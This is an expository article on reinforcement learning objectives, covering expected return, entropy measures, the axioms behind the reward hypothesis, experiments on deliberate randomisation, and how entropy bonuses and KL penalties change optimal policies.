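# Entropy and adaptivity in reinforcement learning objectives beyond reward maximisation

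## Reward, policies, entropy and changing environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Developers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Training normally aims only to maximise the expected sum of rewards. Critics object that this aim gives no value to variety of behaviour and treats learning as the search for a fixed solution, although environments keep changing. Researchers have offered replies and rival objectives, many of which use entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes.

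### The standard objective

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then produces a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery level, either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

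The robot's world is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If the robot starts a search with a high battery, its chance of ending with a low one is the same whatever it did the day before. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future.

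A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy divides the probability among several actions.

The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and favours reaching a goal sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step.

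The standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

maximise over π:  J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | π ]

Here E denotes an average over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. The idea behind this formula is the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

Invented numbers for the can-collecting robot show what a solution looks like. Suppose a successful search yields 2 cans on average, a wait yields half a can, and γ = 0.9. A search on a high battery drains it to low half the time, and a search on a low battery avoids a breakdown 90% of the time. The best policy is then to search in both states. Its expected return from a low battery is 15.7, compared with 14.8 for recharging once and then following the same policy.

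This optimal policy is deterministic, which illustrates a classical result: every finite MDP with discounting has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and stays the same over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count this result among the foundations of the field in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Stochastic policies can also be optimal, but only if they split probability only among actions that tie for best. Randomising never raises the expected return above that of the best deterministic policy, since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

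The result assumes that the agent sees the full state, but often the agent sees only part, as when a robot in a maze sees a corridor that looks like many others. A memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation, may then do worse than one that also uses earlier observations.

### What entropy measures

For a distribution that gives probability pᵢ to outcome i, Shannon entropy is

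H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. If the robot on a high battery searches half the time and waits half the time, the entropy of its choice is 1 bit. If it searches 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if it always searches, to zero. With n options the maximum is log₂ n, which only the uniform distribution reaches. Many papers use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else. For continuous actions an integral replaces the sum, and the result can then be negative.

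An agent moving through an environment produces several distributions, each with its own entropy, and arguments about reward and variety often conflate them.

Policy entropy is the entropy of the action probabilities in a given state. State-visitation entropy measures how evenly the agent's visits are spread over the possible states. A common version, which appears in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), starts from the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state,

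d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

and state-visitation entropy is the entropy of d. Path entropy treats the whole sequence of states and actions as one random outcome. Finally, the environment has randomness of its own, the entropy of the next state once the current state and action are known. The agent cannot reduce this randomness in any one place, but it can move towards noisier or quieter places.

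Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) show in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* that path entropy from a known starting state equals the expected policy entropy plus the expected randomness of the environment, summed over the steps of the path. High path entropy may therefore come from varied choices or from a noisy environment.

Three walkers in a long corridor illustrate the differences. Each starts in the same place and takes 20 steps, moving one place left or right each time. The first flips a coin before every step to choose its direction. The second flips a coin once and keeps going in that direction. The third always takes the same action, but a gusty wind blows it left or right with equal probability. The table gives the entropies in bits. It sums policy entropy and environmental randomness over the 20 steps, and pools state visits over the same steps without discounting.

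| Walker | Policy entropy | Environment's randomness | Path entropy | State-visitation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at every step | 20 | 0 | 20 | 3.7 |
| One coin, then straight on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Same action, random wind | 0 | 20 | 20 | 3.7 |

The first and third walkers trace the same random walk, although one has the highest possible policy entropy and the other has none. The second walker has hardly any path entropy, yet it spreads its visits evenly over 40 places, while the coin-flipper spends nine-tenths of its time within five places of the start. Tiapkin and colleagues similarly report that, in a chain of 31 states where each move had a 10% chance of going the wrong way, the policy with the highest path entropy spread its visits less widely than the policy with the highest state-visitation entropy.

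The ranking also depends on how visits are counted. Their preferred definition measures the spread at each step separately and adds the results. The second walker then scores lower than the first, because it can be in only two places at any given step.

High state-visitation entropy also does not imply that the agent has learnt much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) contains a small example with a starting state, two end states and two actions. One action is a test that gives information about which of two possible worlds the agent is in. The other sends the agent to an end state chosen by a fair coin flip. The coin flip divides the visits evenly, so every policy that maximises state-visitation entropy chooses it first with probability 1, and the agent learns nothing about which world it is in.

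The same distinction arises when researchers evaluate algorithms. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) mainly makes claims about the randomness of actions, but it also reports state coverage for its method, ReMAC. The researchers pooled 50,500 visited states for each training run and estimated the entropy of that collection. They found no consistent improvement over soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards policy entropy, and left open whether ReMAC would improve coverage on harder exploration tasks.

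Some objectives weight the sources of variety separately. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) gives policy entropy one weight and the randomness of the environment another. Setting the second weight to zero removes any direct reward for that randomness.

A related quantity compares two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q:

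KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them can change its value. If p is an even split between two actions and q is a 90/10 split, KL(p‖q) is 0.74 bits and KL(q‖p) is 0.53 bits. KL(p‖q) is infinite if an outcome with positive probability under p has zero probability under q.

When q is uniform over n options, KL(p‖q) equals log₂ n − H(p), so penalising a policy's KL divergence from uniform is equivalent to rewarding its entropy only if every state offers the same number of actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that when the number varies, an entropy objective draws the agent towards states with many actions, but the KL penalty does not.

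### Environments that change

An ordinary MDP has fixed transition probabilities and a fixed reward function. In a non-stationary environment, the rewards or the dynamics change over time. Randomness alone does not make an environment non-stationary. For example, the outcome of rolling a fair die is unpredictable, but the odds stay the same.

An environment can change abruptly or gradually. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) models change as a sequence of switches, with one set of rules up to a certain time and another after it. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models it as a hidden quantity that drifts gradually, altering the dynamics, and may return to earlier values. Rewards and dynamics can also change independently. In the navigation tests in *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning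 in Dynamic Environments* (2025), one version moves the goal, which changes the reward. Another moves a puddle, which changes how the agent's movements turn out, and a third moves both.

Only some changes in an environment call for a different action. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) distinguish virtual drift, in which new kinds of input appear but the old answers remain right, from real drift, in which the right answer to a familiar input changes. They formally define both for classification, but the distinction also applies to actions.

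Suppose the robot's office gets a red carpet. The robot's camera now produces images unlike any before, and the robot may have to learn to spot cans against red. But what it learnt on the grey floor is still correct, and it should still take the same action when its battery is low.

Suppose instead that the battery ages, so that a search on a low battery avoids a breakdown only 60% of the time rather than 90%. The battery reading is the same as before, but with the other numbers unchanged, recharging now has an expected return of 12.4 and searching 11.7. Starting from a high battery, a robot that kept its old policy would have an expected return of 10.1, compared with 13.8 for one that switched to recharging.

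Whether an environment counts as non-stationary depends partly on what the state includes. If the robot's state recorded the battery's age, and the battery aged according to fixed probabilities, the whole history could be modelled as one larger MDP whose rules never change.

### Two objections to reward maximisation

Critics object that the standard objective gives variety no value of its own. Trying different actions is useful only if it brings more reward, and once the agent knows the best action, the objective gives it no reason to do anything else. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues go furthest in response, proposing agents whose goal is to occupy as wide a range of future actions and states as possible, with food and other rewards serving only as means to that end.

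Reinforcement learning research treats learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, typically an optimal policy. Abel and colleagues call this one of the field's dogmas and propose treating learning as adaptation that doesn't stop at a final solution.

Judging either objection is easier if we distinguish the objective, the training algorithm and the finished policy, because an objection may apply to one and not the others. The objective is the formula that ranks policies. The training algorithm changes the policy based on experience. The finished policy is the rule the agent follows after training.

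Random behaviour in training does not show that the objective rewards variety. A common algorithm takes a random action 10% of the time to gather information and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. The objective is still expected return, and the finished policy may be fully deterministic. It would also be a mistake to infer that the objective favours an action because a trained agent repeats it. If several actions are equally good under the objective, the algorithm determined which one the agent repeats.

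In their objection about learning, Abel and colleagues mainly criticise the habit of designing algorithms to settle on one policy and judging them by whether they do. Maximising expected return does not require learning to stop, and a policy that is no longer being trained can still respond to change if it takes past observations into account. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that an algorithm with limited computation may need to keep adapting even in a stationary environment.

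## Why expected reward never favours randomness for its own sake

### The claim that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the most ambitious case for reward maximisation. It hypothesises that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich environment will acquire most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to tell good nuts from bad ones, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are, so it doesn't need separate objectives for perception, memory and social skill.

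The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any goal that a reward can express, whereas the reward hypothesis concerns which goals those are. As evidence, Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It found new opening sequences and learnt to play safe when ahead, without being rewarded for either. They conjecture that the same will happen in richer environments, but offer no guarantee.

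Silver and colleagues treat variety and adaptivity as abilities like any other. They expect an agent to randomise if opponents would otherwise exploit it, and to keep learning if its life is too varied for preprogrammed behaviour. Critics can accept this and still object that variety then has value only insofar as the environment happens to reward it.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) attacks the hypothesis more broadly. Silver and colleagues imagined a kitchen robot that learns to handle utensils and talk to children because it maximises cleanliness. Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer must supply constraints and decide how to trade off conflicting aims, so much of the intelligence comes from the designer. Glukhov also compares the hypothesis to behaviourism and to the economist's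 model of people as maximisers of wealth, two theories that explained some behaviour well but failed when their supporters extended them to everything.

Two of Glukhov's examples concern variety. He describes evolution as exploration driven by variation, with reproduction necessary but not the goal. In bumblebee colonies, very few bees can solve a puzzle by trial and error, while most need training or a skilled bee to watch. Glukhov suggests that artificial agents should likewise differ in how readily they learn, instead of all copying the best local policy.

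Most of these arguments show that a good reward is hard to write, not that maximisation is the wrong aim. A mixed colony may even maximise a reward given to the colony as a whole. The narrower claim, that expected reward never favours randomness for its own sake, can be proved mathematically.

### Why a random policy is never the only optimum

Let m(s, a) be the number of times that a policy π is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted:

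m(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

If R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, the expected return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) m(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, build their proofs on this identity. Expected return is linear in the visits: each visit adds a fixed amount, and nothing in the formula depends on how evenly the visits are spread.

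The can-collecting robot shows what linearity implies. With the original battery, a search earns 2 on average when the charge is high and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 when it is low. Recharging earns nothing. The table compares three policies for a robot that starts with a low charge and always searches when the charge is high.

| Policy on a low battery | Searches on high | Searches on low | Recharges | Expected return |
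|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 1.41 | 8.59 | 0 | 15.7 |
| Always recharge | 6.21 | 0 | 3.79 | 12.4 |
| Toss a coin each time | 4.74 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 13.4 |

The coin-tosser's visits are a weighted average of the other two rows, with a weight of about 0.31 on always searching and 0.69 on always recharging. Its return is the same weighted average of those two policies' returns, so it cannot exceed the better one. The weights differ from the coin's 50/50 odds because each choice affects how often the robot runs low again.

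Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, a classical result with a short proof. Suppose a policy with the highest possible expected return mixes actions a and b in some state that it can reach. Its expected return from that state is a weighted average of the expected returns from taking a or b now and then following the policy. If one of these were higher, shifting probability towards that action would raise the policy's return, so the policy would not have been optimal. The two are therefore equal, and always taking a in that state does just as well. Repeating this in every state removes all the randomness without lowering the expected return.

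A random policy is therefore never the only optimal one. The simplest case is a single choice between two actions that each pay 1. If the agent takes one of them with probability p, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1

whatever p is. An even split, a 90/10 split and a fixed choice all tie. If one action pays 1.01 instead, an even split earns 1.005 and always taking the better action is the only optimum. The objective has nothing against variety among equals, but it gives up all variety for a hundredth of a point.

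Skalse and Abate give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where no reward that depends only on the state and action can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the unique optimum, because any reward that makes it optimal also makes "always play rock" optimal. Silver and colleagues remark that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour. For random behaviour, this is true only in the weak sense that the behaviour can tie with others for the highest expected reward.

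The proof relies on R(s, a) staying the same when the policy changes. It does not apply to an entropy bonus, because the bonus rewards the agent according to its own action probabilities.

### The axioms behind expected reward

Why average over outcomes at all? The standard justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to reinforcement learning by treating each finite history of observations and actions as an outcome. A policy acting in an environment then produces a lottery over histories. The theorem has four axioms:

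- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent likes A at least as much as B if and only if it likes a p chance of A and otherwise C at least as much as a p chance of B and otherwise C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
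- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The chocolate is the same in both cases, so it should make no difference.

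Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The reward for each step can then be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the agent's history. But this reward may depend on the whole history, whereas the usual reward in an MDP is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

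Markov rewards need a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for experiencing the step t and then the lottery A. In terms of utility, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

A shared first step may shrink the difference between two futures by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it may not reverse their order. When γ(t) = 1, an agent facing two histories with equal chances does not care which of them the extra step delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ give

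u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and history h. Their discount can vary from step to step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to a fixed discount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already shown that preferences without memory lead to a reward for each step and a multiplier on the future, and that a plain sum of rewards needs a stronger condition.

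Strictly preferring to randomise violates independence. Suppose that A and B are equally good and the agent prefers a coin toss between them to either one. By independence, replacing A with B in the toss leaves its value unchanged. Both outcomes are then B, so the original toss cannot be better than B. If A is strictly better than B, replacing B with A improves the toss and makes both outcomes A, so A is better than the original toss. This argument does not use the fifth axiom, and even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot make a lottery better than all of its outcomes.

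### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

The reward hypothesis holds when the axioms do, but some natural goals violate them. Skalse and Abate study three kinds of such goals. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

Goals with several rewards are the most relevant to randomness. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a goal's ranking of policies only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Maximising the smallest expected return usually fails this condition. Suppose an agent has one dose of medicine and two patients, and each patient's recovery is a separate reward worth 1. Giving the dose to a fixed patient leaves the other with an expected return of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose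 who gets the dose gives each patient an expected return of ½, and this random policy is the unique optimum under the rule.

Limits on averages can also make a mixed policy best. Suppose a fast delivery route earns a reward of 1 and adds 1 to a pollution score, while a slow route earns nothing and subtracts 1, and the average pollution score must not exceed zero. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, and always taking the slow route earns nothing. The best policy takes each route half the time, for an average reward of ½. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity.

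Markov rewards also cannot express risk-averse goals, but for a different reason. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a concave utility, such as the square root of the return. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a utility across all possible histories, because the only utilities it can reproduce are those that rescale the return or add a constant to it.

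The last group, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do, such as always remaining able to return to the starting point. For any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can return and reward it for staying in them. But no single reward works across all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what the agent could do.

A 2022 abstract of this work, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, presented the results as a disproof. Bowling and colleagues prefer to say that the hypothesis holds under exact conditions. The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but differ over whether a preference that violates an axiom still counts as a goal, and over how much of the past a reward may depend on. Silver and colleagues assert that rewards can represent risk-averse utilities. This is true if the state records the total so far, because the reward at each step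 can then be the increase in the square root of that total. Adding memory does not let a reward represent the rule for the two patients in the medicine example, because that rule violates the independence axiom.

### Randomness as a means

Decision theorists usually argue that randomness is worth having when it helps achieve some other goal. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always plays rock will lose every round once the opponent has worked this out. Choosing each move at random with equal probability gives an expected score of zero, whatever the opponent does.

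This is consistent with the proof, because an opponent who anticipates the policy changes the environment whenever the policy changes. Against an opponent with fixed habits, a deterministic policy is again optimal. If the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, always playing paper earns 0.1 a round on average and is the only best response. Silver and colleagues count the ability to exploit an opponent's mistakes as an advantage of reward maximisation over equilibrium play.

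Randomness can also make up for missing memory. Suppose a robot is next to its charger, equally likely to be on the left or the right of it, and the two positions look identical. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, a wrong move leaves it where it is, and γ = 0.9. A memoryless robot that always moves right reaches the charger at once half the time and otherwise never, so its expected return is 0.5. Tossing a coin at every step raises this to 0.91, the highest that any memoryless policy can achieve. A robot that remembers its last move can go right first and then left if that fails, which gives an expected return of 0.95 without any randomness.

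In this example, expected return is still linear in the visits, but the robot cannot choose its visits freely. The coin is useful because the robot has to use the same action probabilities on both sides of the charger.

Identical agents face a similar restriction. Suppose two cleaning robots run the same policy, cannot communicate, and earn 1 if they pick different rooms out of two. A deterministic policy sends both to the same room. If each picks the first room with probability p, they separate with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at ½ when p = ½. If the policy could also use each robot's serial number, it could separate them every time. Glukhov's case for diverse agents has the same structure, since a group may gain from differences among its members and random choice is one way to create them.

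Randomness may also help an agent gather information about an unfamiliar environment. In all of these cases, its value disappears once the agent has a better tool or a less perceptive opponent. The reply therefore explains much useful randomness, but anyone who makes it also accepts the critics' premise that expected reward gives randomness no value of its own.

### Putting variety into the outcomes

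A defender of expected utility can also say that anyone who values variety should include it in the description of the outcomes. For example, someone who dislikes hearing the same song twice has a preference about whole evenings of music, and a utility function over whole evenings can represent that preference.

Markov rewards cannot express some tasks unless the state includes some memory. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested whether rewards can capture a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of trajectories, and found tasks of each kind that they cannot. One example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. The agent should prefer the second action after taking the first,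 and the first after taking the second, so putting the same first step before two futures can reverse their order. Adding the previous action to the state solves the problem.

A reward function can encourage variety without encouraging randomness. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and receives a reward of 1 whenever its action differs from its previous one. Strict alternation earns 1 at every step after the first, while choosing by a fair coin flip earns ½ on average. The deterministic policy produces more of the variety the designer wanted, but it would rank below the coin flip on policy entropy because its entropy is zero.

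Computing reward from the agent's history does not help when the spread of probability is itself what we value. A single history contains the actions the agent took but not the probabilities of the actions it might have taken instead, so a reward computed from that history can at best estimate them. Objectives that score the distribution as a whole, such as state-visitation entropy, are not linear in its probabilities.

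The reply can be extended to the medicine example. Perhaps the real outcome is "this patient received the dose after a fair draw", and fairness has utility. A robot could then have an action that tosses a physical coin, with a reward for tossing it and obeying the result. The optimal policy would be to always toss the coin and obey it, which is deterministic because the randomness comes from the environment. This works, but if outcomes can include the procedure that selected them, almost any preference can be made to satisfy independence, and the axiom no longer rules much out.

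### Giving up independence

The remaining option is to keep the outcomes simple and drop the axiom. Machina (1985) pioneered this approach in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*. As *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) summarises the idea, someone with convex preferences may prefer a mixture of two equally good lotteries to either one, and may then choose randomly on purpose. Many existing models of decisions under risk have this property.

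In one such model, a person has several utility functions and is unsure which to trust. For each function, they find the sure amount of money that would be as good as the lottery, and they value the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. If one lottery looks poor under the first function and another looks poor under the second, a mixture of the two may look tolerable under both, which makes randomising a hedge against not knowing one's own tastes.

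Theories that let someone prefer a coin toss between two lotteries to either lottery face a difficulty once the coin lands. The person now holds one of the lotteries and, by the same preferences, would rather toss again. To avoid tossing forever, they must commit to the result or let the risk they have already taken affect how they value it. Expected utility avoids this difficulty because the toss is never strictly better than both lotteries.

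Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people randomise deliberately. In their main experiment, 80 students chose between pairs of lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. In one "hard" question, one lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the other paid 16, 16, 94 or 94 (20 tokens were worth a dollar). In the "easy" questions, one lottery was clearly better. In a third group, one lottery gave at least as good a chance as the other of winning any given amount or more.

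In the first part of the experiment, the experimenters repeated ten questions, spaced apart and without warning. In a later part, they told subjects in advance that they would ask seven of these questions three times in a row. They paid each subject for one round drawn at random from the two parts, so nobody could gain by building a portfolio of different answers. Once for each question in the first part, subjects could also pay one token to have a computer toss a coin for them.

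When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of subjects changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% still did when the repetitions came in a row. Forgetting cannot explain the changes in a row, and fresh deliberation is unlikely to, because the median response to a hard question took 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds on the repeats, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 subjects who changed answers between consecutive repetitions. Of these, 41 said they had done so deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify.

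The paid coin is a stricter test. Someone who satisfies independence would never buy it, because the toss is worth at most as much as the better lottery and costs a token. Yet 29% of subjects bought it at least once. Subjects who varied their answers to questions repeated in a row were somewhat more likely to violate expected utility in separate questions based on the Allais paradox, a classic test of independence (correlation 0.22).

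Agranov and Ortoleva repeated the in-a-row test with other subjects and other kinds of choice. With stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students varied their answers. So did 34% of 47 students choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 students each dividing money between themselves and two others. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) reports a later experiment in which people could randomise between two options, one of which varied in value. Most people randomised in most questions.

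The interpretation of the 2017 results is still open, because they do not rule out tastes that fluctuate from one moment to the next, even between identical questions. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the rival explanations and found that ordinary variability in choice accounted for most of the mixing and convex preferences for only a small share.

If these subjects did have a taste for randomising, it showed mainly when each option was better in some respect. They hardly ever varied their answers when one option was plainly better, even by a trivial amount. In the in-a-row test, nobody varied their answer when one lottery paid 103 tokens for certain and the other paid 98 for certain. When the better lottery was worth only half a token more on average, just 6% varied their answers across distant repetitions.

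This matters for the most direct way of building a taste for randomness into an objective. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki give conditions under which someone's choices maximise

Σ [u(z) p(z) − c(p(z))]

where p(z) is the probability of choosing option z and c is a convex function that can reward spreading the probability. Setting c(p) = αp log p adds α times the entropy of the choice. Between two actions that each pay 1, the tie then disappears and the even split becomes the unique optimum. If one action pays slightly more, the best policy remains close to even. The subjects did the opposite when the better option was obvious, so the formula describes their hedging badly, but a designer who wants variety among nearly equal actions can still adopt it.

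## How an entropy bonus changes the optimal policy

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) applies this formula, expected value plus α times the entropy of the choice, at every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where H(π(·|s)) is the policy entropy in state s and α, the temperature, is the weight of the bonus relative to reward. This literature uses natural logarithms, so the unit of entropy is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

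### A single choice

Suppose the agent chooses once among actions with rewards r₁, …, rₙ and takes action i with probability pᵢ. It maximises

Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − α Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Let Z = Σᵢ exp(rᵢ/α) and qᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α)/Z. The numbers qᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so they form a policy. Each reward equals α log qᵢ + α log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

α log Z − α KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence vanishes only when p = q, so the unique best policy is q, and its value is α log Z:

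pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

value = α log Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

The table shows the result for two actions with rewards of 2 and 1.

| α | Probability of the better action | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.99995 | 0.0005 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.582 | 2.313 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.525 | 0.692 | 8.444 |

When the entropy bonus has weight α, the relative probability of two actions under the optimal policy depends only on the difference between their rewards divided by α. An action whose reward is α lower than another's is about 2.7 times less likely, and no action's probability reaches zero. If the only two actions have rewards of 1.01 and 1, the optimal policy at α = 0.1 takes the first only 52.5% of the time.

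The reward lost to randomness shrinks quickly as the temperature falls, from 0.269 at α = 1 to 0.00005 at α = 0.1 in the table. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a similar exponential rate for problems with many steps.

The exponential form follows from maximising entropy, and other criteria give other kinds of randomness. *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that gives up a fixed amount of expected utility and then minimises entropy. The agent's optimal policy is the ε-greedy rule, which usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random.

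### The soft Bellman equation

In a longer problem, an action also affects which rewards and entropy bonuses are available later. The solution works backwards. At the last step the agent faces the single choice above. One step earlier it faces the same kind of choice, except that each action's reward now includes the discounted value of the state it leads to. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the general result this way. With the temperature and discount written out, it is

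Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Here s′ is the next state, V(s) is the soft value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the soft value of taking action a there. The first two lines make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has max Q(s, a) in place of the second line. With n actions, the soft version exceeds this maximum by at most α log n, so the difference vanishes as α approaches zero.

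For the can-collecting robot with its original battery, the reward-maximising policy searches in both states. With α = 1, the best policy on a high battery searches 79% of the time and waits 21%. On a low battery it searches 60% of the time, waits 22% and recharges 18%. The expected return from a low battery drops from 15.7 to 12.3. The soft value is 20.4 because it includes about 8 from future entropy bonuses. With α = 0.1, the robot searches more than 99.9% of the time in both states and loses less than 0.01 of its return.

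The soft value also makes the agent favour states where it will have several good options. Suppose two doors each lead to a room with ten boxes, and the agent may open one box. In the first room, every box gives a reward of 1. In the second, one box gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give nothing. A reward maximiser that knows what each box gives is indifferent between the doors. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the first room has a soft value of 1.23 and the second 1.00, so the optimal policy takes the first door with probability 0.91. This preference doesn't reduce the agent's reward here, but *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that it can also make an inferior policy optimal under the entropy-regularised objective.

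### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

An entropy bonus is a special case of a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the objective is expected reward minus α KL(p‖p⁰), where p⁰ is the reference, the same derivation gives

pᵢ ∝ p⁰ᵢ exp(rᵢ/α)

value = α log Σᵢ p⁰ᵢ exp(rᵢ/α)

With a uniform reference, p⁰ᵢ cancels out and the best policy is the same as before. Other references shift the policy towards the actions they make more likely. Suppose an action with reward 2 has probability 0.1 under the reference, and an action with reward 1 has probability 0.9. At α = 1, the optimal policy chooses the better action with probability 0.23, compared with 0.73 under a uniform reference. At α = 0.1, the non-uniform reference still gives a probability of 0.9996. An action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Developers of language models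 use such a penalty to keep a model close to its reference model.

Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that each positive temperature α has exactly one optimal policy. In a finite MDP, provided the reference allows some policy with the highest return, these optimal policies converge as α falls to zero to the return-maximising policy with the smallest average KL penalty. In the two-room example, this policy still takes the first door with probability 10/11. The gap between the rooms' soft values shrinks in proportion to α, but the policy depends on the gap divided by α, so the preference for the first door remains.

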